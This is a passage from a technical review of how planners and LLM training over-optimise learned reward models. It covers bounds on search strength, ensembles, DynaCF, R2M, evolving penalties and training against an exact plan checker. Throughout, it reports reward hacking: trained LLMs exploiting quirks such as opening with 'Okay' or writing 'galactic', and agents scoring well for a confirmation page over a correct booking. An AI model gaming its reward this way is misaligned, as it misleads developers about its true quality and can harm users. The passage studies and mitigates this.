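- The weight for adding a particular step is the agent's probability of choosing that step, multiplied by the score of the resulting beginning.

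Suppose the current beginning scores 0.6, and the agent is equally likely to take either of two next steps, each leading to a score of 0.1. The weights are 0.6 for going back and 0.05 for each step forward, so when the planner moves, it goes back 86% of the time. If both next steps also led to scores of 0.6, it would go back half the time. Overrating a beginning therefore makes the planner move to it more often, but also makes the planner more likely to go back from it.

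VGB's main guarantee requires an exact check of finished plans and step scores that are always within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value. Under these conditions, VGB produces valid plans in nearly the same proportions as running the agent a huge number of times and keeping only the valid plans. Errors in the step scores then slow the search without distorting its results.

For plans of *H* steps, the number of moves backtracking needs grows roughly as *H*³, and a known modification reduces this to *H*². With 30 steps, that is 27,000 or 900 moves, before multiplying by constants and by (1 + ε)⁴, which is 16 if scores can be off by a factor of two. But with an exact check, the planner could instead rerun the agent until a run passes. Nine hundred moves are enough for 30 complete runs, and an agent that succeeds 40% of the time needs 2.5 on average, so backtracking makes sense only where unaided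 success is very rare.

Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a weaker guarantee for scores that are accurate only on average and for tasks without an exact check. In these settings, VGB gives most good plans a probability not too far below what they should have, but the bound on the number of moves grows as *H*⁵.

The VGB experiments are small, covering tasks such as balancing brackets, writing Python test cases, and composing sentences without the letter "e". They mostly measure how closely the outputs match the intended distribution. In the Python task, VGB matched the intended range of test-case lengths better than forward-only sampling, but two other measures showed no clear difference. The gains usually required extra computation.

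An LLM solving a math problem can backtrack just by deleting a line, but an agent also has to return its environment to an earlier state. For example, if the agent has already paid for a ticket on a live booking site, deleting that step from its plan doesn't cancel the ticket.

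## What limits over-optimisation

Developers can limit over-optimisation by weakening the search, improving the score, labelling different traces, or replacing the learned judge with an exact check. Bakshi and Bose found that their robot planners lost reward when they searched hard, and their theorem shows how hard a planner can safely search given the error in its score.

### How much gain a score can guarantee

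Suppose a planner gives each of its N proposals a weight. The promised gain is how far the weighted average score lies above the plain average score, and the true gain is the same difference in true reward. Bakshi and Bose proved that

|true gain − promised gain| ≤ σₑ · *s*.

Here σₑ is the error spread, the standard deviation across the proposals of the score minus the true reward. An error that is the same for every proposal doesn't add to it. The other factor, *s*, is the distance moved:

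*s* = √(average of (*wᵢ* − 1)²),

where *wᵢ* is N times the weight of proposal *i*. The distance is 0 for equal weights and √(N − 1) when the planner picks a single proposal, which is about 16 for N = 256.

The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The difference between the promised and true gains equals the average of (*wᵢ* − 1)(*eᵢ* − *ē*), where *eᵢ* is the error on proposal *i* and *ē* is the average error. By the inequality, the size of this average is at most the product of the two factors' root mean squares, *s* and σₑ.

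The table applies the theorem to 256 proposals whose scores are normally distributed with a spread of 1. The planner keeps some of the top-scoring proposals and weights them equally. The guaranteed gain is the promised gain minus σₑ · *s*.

| Proposals kept | Distance moved | Promised gain | Guaranteed gain, σₑ = 0.5 | Guaranteed gain, σₑ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 256 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best 128 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
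| Best 64 | 1.7 | 1.27 | 0.40 | −0.46 |
| Best 16 | 3.9 | 1.97 | 0.03 | −1.90 |
| Best 1 | 16.0 | 2.8 | −5.2 | −13.2 |

Picking the single highest-scoring proposal offers the largest potential gain but the weakest guarantee. Even with an error spread of 0.5, the reward model can overrate one of 256 proposals by 8 points and score the other 255 correctly. A planner that takes the top score would then pick the overrated proposal.

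With an error spread of 1, equal to the spread of the scores, no choice guarantees a gain. By the same inequality, the promised gain is at most *s* times the score spread, so the guaranteed gain is at most

(score spread − σₑ) · *s*.

Once σₑ is as large as the spread in scores, this is 0 or less whatever weights the planner uses. At that point, the proposals might all be equally good and differ in score only because of error.

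When the error spread is smaller than the score spread, the weights with the best guarantee are *wᵢ* = max(0, (scoreᵢ − *k*)/λ). The cutoff *k* is set so that the weights average 1, and λ is a temperature, as in the averaging planner described earlier. The guarantee is highest at the temperature where λ · *s* = σₑ. A planner can check this condition from its own weights if σₑ is known.

Bakshi and Bose tested this rule on 2,042 situations from the robot tasks, using the true error spread. The rule never chose worse than equal weights would have. Ordinary hard search gained more on average in 10 of 13 settings, but in its worst situation it lost between 1.6 and 8.0 standard deviations. A planner that chooses a new action 150 times per run has many chances to encounter such a situation.

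### Setting the search strength from 100 comparisons

A deployed planner can't compute its error spread because it doesn't know the true reward. To estimate the spread, Bakshi and Bose first put the true reward in the score's units, by rescaling it to fit the scores as closely as possible. This gives

σₑ = score spread · √(1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between scores and true rewards across the proposals. The error spread reaches the score spread when ρ falls to 0, so a planner can guarantee a gain only if the correlation is positive. The calibrated rule estimates it as follows:

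1. A person, or a program that knows the true reward, ranks 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals. The share that the reward model orders the same way is *c*.
2. The estimated correlation is sin(π(*c* − 0.5)). This inverts the formula given earlier for the share of pairs that a model orders correctly, and it also assumes normal distributions.
3. Before each action, the planner works out σₑ from this correlation and the current score spread, then sets the temperature so that λ · *s* = σₑ. If the estimated correlation is 0 or negative, it gives every proposal the same weight.

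| Share ordered correctly (*c*) | Estimated correlation | σₑ as a share of the score spread | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.1 |
| 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.6 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0 (no search) |

The last column assumes normally distributed scores. Even a reward model that orders three-quarters of the pairs correctly justifies only limited search, at a distance far below the 16 for picking the best of 256.

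A sample of 100 pairs gives only a rough estimate of *c*. The standard error is about 0.05, so if the true share is 0.60, the sample could give 0.50 or 0.70, and the planner would then estimate a correlation of 0 or 0.59. The planner also uses one estimate for every situation, although a reward model may rank proposals well at the start of a task and badly near the end. Bakshi and Bose therefore describe the rule as an empirical safeguard, not a guarantee for each situation. A cautious developer can use the lower end of the likely range for *c*, which reduces both the losses and the gains.

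### How the fixes compare

Bakshi and Bose compared this rule with several other fixes. A **cautious ensemble** scores each plan with five reward models and subtracts the standard deviation of their scores from the average. If one plan averages 5.0 with a standard deviation of 2.0 and another averages 4.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, their final scores are 3.0 and 3.5, so the planner prefers the second. Another fix adjusts the temperature automatically, without any comparisons. The table gives the average true reward.

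| Method | Cheetah, crowd labels | Hopper, crowd labels | Drawer, 500 program labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 program labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, no planner | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| Equal weights | 233 | 418 | 852 | 852 | 1,051 |
| Ordinary hard search | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| Cautious ensemble, hard search | 295 | 374 | 801 | 261 | 406 |
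| Automatic temperature | 521 | 569 | 650 | 262 | 662 |
| Calibrated rule | 357 | 539 | 840 | 852 | 959 |

The calibrated rule was the safest on the arm tasks, where it succeeded in all 50 runs of each setting. With the human drawer labels, it did not search at all, because every set of 100 comparisons gave an estimated correlation of 0 or less. Its score of 852 is therefore the same as for equal weights. Every fix that kept searching hard with those labels failed.

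Outside the hopper task, however, the calibrated rule did worse than the starting agent alone, so a developer who had measured both would have switched the planner off. The rule did prevent most of the damage from planning, but its caution reduced reward on the window task, where ordinary hard search had helped.

The automatic temperature did better on both walkers, where it beat the starting agent, but worse on the arm. No fix was best everywhere, and most averages for the other fixes come from only ten runs. Joo and Klabjan's rule for keeping varied plans in a beam likewise changes only the search, not the agent or the reward model.

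### When the labeller shares the mistake

For the table above, a program that knew the true reward ranked the 100 pairs. A real robot would need a person to rank them, and the two researchers tried ranking pairs themselves on the drawer task, with a reward model trained on one researcher's labels. When that researcher also ranked the new pairs, the rule made the planner rely too much on the model, and the arm opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs, with an average reward of 574. When the other researcher ranked them, the planner barely searched, and the arm opened the drawer in all 10 runs, with an average reward of 845.

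A labeller's random mistakes lower *c* and make the planner more cautious. But if a labeller who overrates a certain pulling motion both trains and checks the reward model, the labeller and the model will agree about that motion, which raises *c*. The rule can't detect the mistake they share.

Ties made the problem worse. Both researchers called about 70% of the pairs too close to decide, and the pairs they did decide were probably the easier ones. Correcting for this raised the result with the first researcher's rankings from 574 to 822, again with 10 successes in 10 runs. The ties may therefore account for much of the failure, but probably not all of it, because the second researcher's rankings had about as many ties and the planner stayed cautious with them without any correction.

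### Why ensembles share mistakes

An ensemble helps when its members make different mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what happens when the mistakes overlap. If *J* reward models have errors with the same variance and an average correlation of *r*, the variance of their average error is

variance of one model's error × [1/*J* + (1 − 1/*J*) · *r*].

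Averaging four reward models cuts the error variance to a quarter of a single model's if their errors are independent (*r* = 0), but only to 62.5% if the errors have a correlation of *r* = 0.5. At that correlation, adding more models cannot reduce the variance below half.

In tests of reward models for text, Afrin and Shihab found that four models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. By the formula, that implies a correlation of about 0.56, so even an unlimited number of such models would be equivalent to only 1.8. The true figures may be somewhat better, because the researchers had to substitute another learned judge for the true quality, and that judge's random errors look exactly like an error that all the models share.

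Reward models trained on the same labels share any gaps in those labels. If every successful booking in the data ends with a confirmation page, five models trained from different random starts may all learn to reward the page. All five will then give the non-refundable $362 booking a very high score. The cautious ensemble penalises only disagreement between models, so it subtracts almost nothing from that score.

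The five scores alone cannot reveal this kind of error. Suppose all five models give the booking a 2. The scores would be the same whether it deserves a 2 or a 0, so distinguishing the two cases takes outside evidence, such as the fare rules. Bakshi and Bose found that disagreement among their five models understated the true error spread by a factor of up to 2.8.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a similar limit for LLMs trained on the average score of an ensemble of reward models. As the ensemble grows, the result approaches that of training on the average of all the reward models the same process could produce. Random differences from that average shrink in proportion to 1/√*n* for *n* reward models, but any bias in the process remains. The proof assumes that each reward model comes from an independent training run,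 and the researchers did not test ensembles experimentally.

Ensembles still help somewhat. Afrin and Shihab used five reward models to choose among 32 answers that a very small LLM had written for each grade-school mathematics problem. Choosing the answer with the highest average score gave a correct answer for 10% of 120 test problems, compared with 7.5% for the best single model. A perfect choice would have reached 37%. Taking the lowest of the five scores, penalising disagreement or weighting the models by their errors did not reliably beat the plain average. With so few correct answers to find, the test could have missed modest differences between these methods.

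### Training against shortcuts

Developers can also try to stop a reward model from learning a shortcut in the first place. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) does this for chatbot answers. It uses fixed rules to remove headings, repetition or a confident tone from the preferred answer in each pair while keeping the content. The reward model then scores the edited answer. If its preference changes a lot, it depended on presentation, and the pair counts for less in training.

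In simplified form, the weight of a pair is

max(0.1, 1 − change in the score gap),

with an extra deduction if the edit reverses the preference. Suppose the preferred answer leads by 1.5 points, and removing its headings cuts the lead to 0.9. The change is 0.6, so the pair gets a weight of 0.4 for that step. The method recalculates the weights throughout training because the model's shortcuts change as it learns.

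Liu and colleagues tested DynaCF on RM-Bench, which includes hard pairs where the worse answer has the more polished style. A 4-billion-parameter reward model ordered 41.3% of these pairs correctly after ordinary training and 50.0% with DynaCF. An 8-billion-parameter model improved from 49.8% to 54.4%. Guessing would score 50%, so DynaCF removed the smaller model's overall bias towards the polished answer but left it no better than chance at ordering the pairs.

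The weights have to be recalculated during training, which added about 12% to the computation. When the researchers calculated them only once, before training, accuracy on the hard pairs fell to 38.5%, lower than with ordinary training.

Lowering a pair's weight does not add information. If the goal and the confirmation message always occur together in the training traces, every pair may get roughly the same low weight, and training still gives the model no basis for scoring the goal above the message. The rules also cover only shortcuts that the developers thought of. Liu and colleagues tested the reward models on fixed pairs of chatbot answers, without a planner or agent optimising against them, so the effect on over-optimisation is unknown.

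### Labelling the planner's own runs

The most effective fix in the robot experiments was to change which pairs were labelled. Bakshi and Bose had a budget of 500 drawer labels. They trained a reward model on 250 ordinary pairs, had the planner search with it, and used the other 250 labels on pairs from the resulting runs. The program again supplied the labels.

| Labels | Ordinary hard search | Cautious ensemble, hard search |
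|---|---|---|
| 500 from existing data | 504 | 801 |
| 250 from existing data, 250 from the planner's runs | 834 | 975 |

With the cautious ensemble, the mixed labels worked about as well as 2,000 ordinary labels. The result of 975 was higher than the starting agent's 898, so the planner was worth using in this case.

The new labels cover the situations that the planner reaches. If the arm leaves its hand in a corner that the reward model scores too highly, the new pairs include runs that end there, labelled as worse. For reward models that are weighted sums of features, Bakshi and Bose also prove that the number of labels needed to guarantee a gain grows in proportion to how much more the proposals vary than the labelled pairs did. Labelling the proposals reduces that difference.

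This evidence comes from a single simulated task. In the experiments by Tien and colleagues described earlier, a robot still performed poorly after 50 rounds of retraining the reward model on its latest runs. Their robot learned by reinforcement learning, so it could drift far from where it started. The drawer planner always searched near the same starting agent, which may have made its mistakes easier to cover.

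### Updating the reward model without new labels

An agent changes constantly during training, and new labels to keep its reward model up to date cost money. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents R2M, a method that aims to keep the reward model current without new labels. R2M gives the reward model access to the internal activations that the LLM being trained computes for each answer. Huang and colleagues found that answers with similar activations tend to get similar scores and human judgments.

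After each training step, R2M treats the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each question as a preference pair and updates a small part of the reward model on these pairs. A second training objective spreads out the scores within each group of answers, because the scores tend to bunch together as the LLM's answers become more alike.

On AlpacaEval 2, a chat test in which an LLM judge compares answers with those of a reference model, R2M raised the win rate of Llama 3 8B from 30.2% to 38.2%. Updating only the final scoring layer, without using the LLM's internal numbers, gave a win rate of 31.8%. On a summarisation task, R2M raised the win rate from 75.3% to 81.6%. The reward model's accuracy at predicting human preferences on held-out chat pairs also rose, from 72.3% to 77.4% with one LLM and to 78.6% with another.

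Surprisingly, a reward model can improve by training on its own rankings. Huang and colleagues attribute this to information in the LLM's internal numbers, and replacing these with random noise did remove the benefit. But if the reward model ranks a bad answer first, R2M trains it to score that answer even higher. The researchers argue that spreading out the scores doesn't amplify errors on average, but their argument assumes that errors are random, and a consistent preference for confirmation pages would not average out.

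R2M has been tested only on chat and summarisation. Huang and colleagues don't track true quality as optimisation gets stronger, so their results can't show whether it rises and then falls. The method is also meant for agents that are still being trained. When a best-of-N planner uses a fixed agent, there is no drift for the reward model to follow, but it can still overrate the top-scoring candidates.

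### Penalties that change during training

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, leave the reward model alone and add penalties for whatever the LLM starts to exploit. In their method, Dynalize, the reward for an answer is

score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered.

Every five training steps, a large LLM reads 32 recent answers with their scores and looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to favour. It can add one penalty at a time. A smaller LLM then checks every new answer against the list of penalties, and the system drops a penalty once no checked answer triggers it.

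The researchers trained one LLM to reply as a mental-health counsellor and another to write short stories. Separate benchmarks measured quality. The table gives the best score during training and the score after 200 steps.

| Task | Reward model only, best | Reward model only, final | With penalties, best | With penalties, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | 3.69 | 3.37 | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Story writing | 58.9 | 54.8 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

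Without penalties, quality rose and then fell while the learned score kept rising. About 60% of the counsellor's replies came to start with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". With penalties, quality peaked higher and fell less afterwards. The result also held when two other LLMs judged the counselling replies.

Baldo and colleagues then tested whether the reward model could learn the penalties from training data. They built about 15,000 new pairs in which the preferred reply triggered no penalty and the rejected one triggered at least one, and retrained the model on these and the roughly 30,000 original pairs. The LLM still over-optimised the new score, mostly through different behaviours. The reward model's test accuracy barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%, so a developer could not have told from that figure alone whether retraining had helped.

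This seems to conflict with the drawer experiment, where labels on the planner's runs helped a lot. One difference is that the program's labels in the drawer task depended on the true reward. Baldo and colleagues chose preferred replies partly for their high scores under the old reward model, so the new pairs could carry over biases that no penalty had covered. An LLM in training can also develop new habits over many steps, while the drawer planner searched only a narrow range of plans.

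The LLM that proposes penalties can penalise a habit only after it appears in the answers of the LLM being trained, and only if it recognises the habit as bad. That is easier when the habit is saying "Okay" than when a booking is wrong because the agent didn't open a fare rule. The tests covered only counselling conversations and stories. An agent that buys tickets could do real harm before it received its first penalty, unless it trained in a simulated shop.

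### Training against an exact checker

Developers can drop the learned score where an exact checker exists. Belcamino and colleagues used the plan checker VAL as the reward when they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter LLM on ten kinds of planning problem, such as stacking blocks and running a ferry. The LLM couldn't earn the full reward with a plan that only looked valid.

After one pass through the data imitating correct plans, 51.9% of the LLM's plans were valid. Half a pass of training against VAL then raised this to 80.1%. Imitation alone reached 75.2% after two passes and 82.9% after three. Training against VAL therefore needed fewer passes and no example plans after the first stage, but each pass took about five times as long because the LLM had to write several plans for every problem and VAL had to check them.

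The results behind the average vary widely by type of problem. The table compares the VAL-trained version with three passes of imitation, both using the same compact format for plans. It shows the percentage of valid plans on 100 test problems of each type.

| Kind of problem | Imitation only | One pass of imitation, then VAL |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 4 | 92 |
| Scheduling satellites | 16 | 34 |
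| Parking cars | 62 | 14 |
| Average of all ten kinds | 72.2 | 78.1 |

Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The VAL-trained model may also have done badly at parking because it had only one pass of imitation training. An LLM that rarely writes a valid plan rarely earns the full reward, so it has little to learn from.

None of the LLMs wrote a valid plan in 500 attempts on two kinds of problem that were not in the training data. Most of the plans used correct syntax and broke few preconditions, but they looped without reaching the goal. The small reward for plans that stop short of the goal is unlikely to be the cause, because the LLMs trained only by imitation failed in the same way. Belcamino and colleagues conclude that the LLM mainly learned patterns specific to the ten kinds of problem. They note that a larger model or more varied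 training might do better.

VAL still works on the unfamiliar problems because it needs only their PDDL description. A planner that checks its candidates with VAL would reject all 500 plans and could report that it had found no solution. A planner with a learned score would still carry out the highest-scoring plan, unless its developers had set a minimum score and the plan fell below it.
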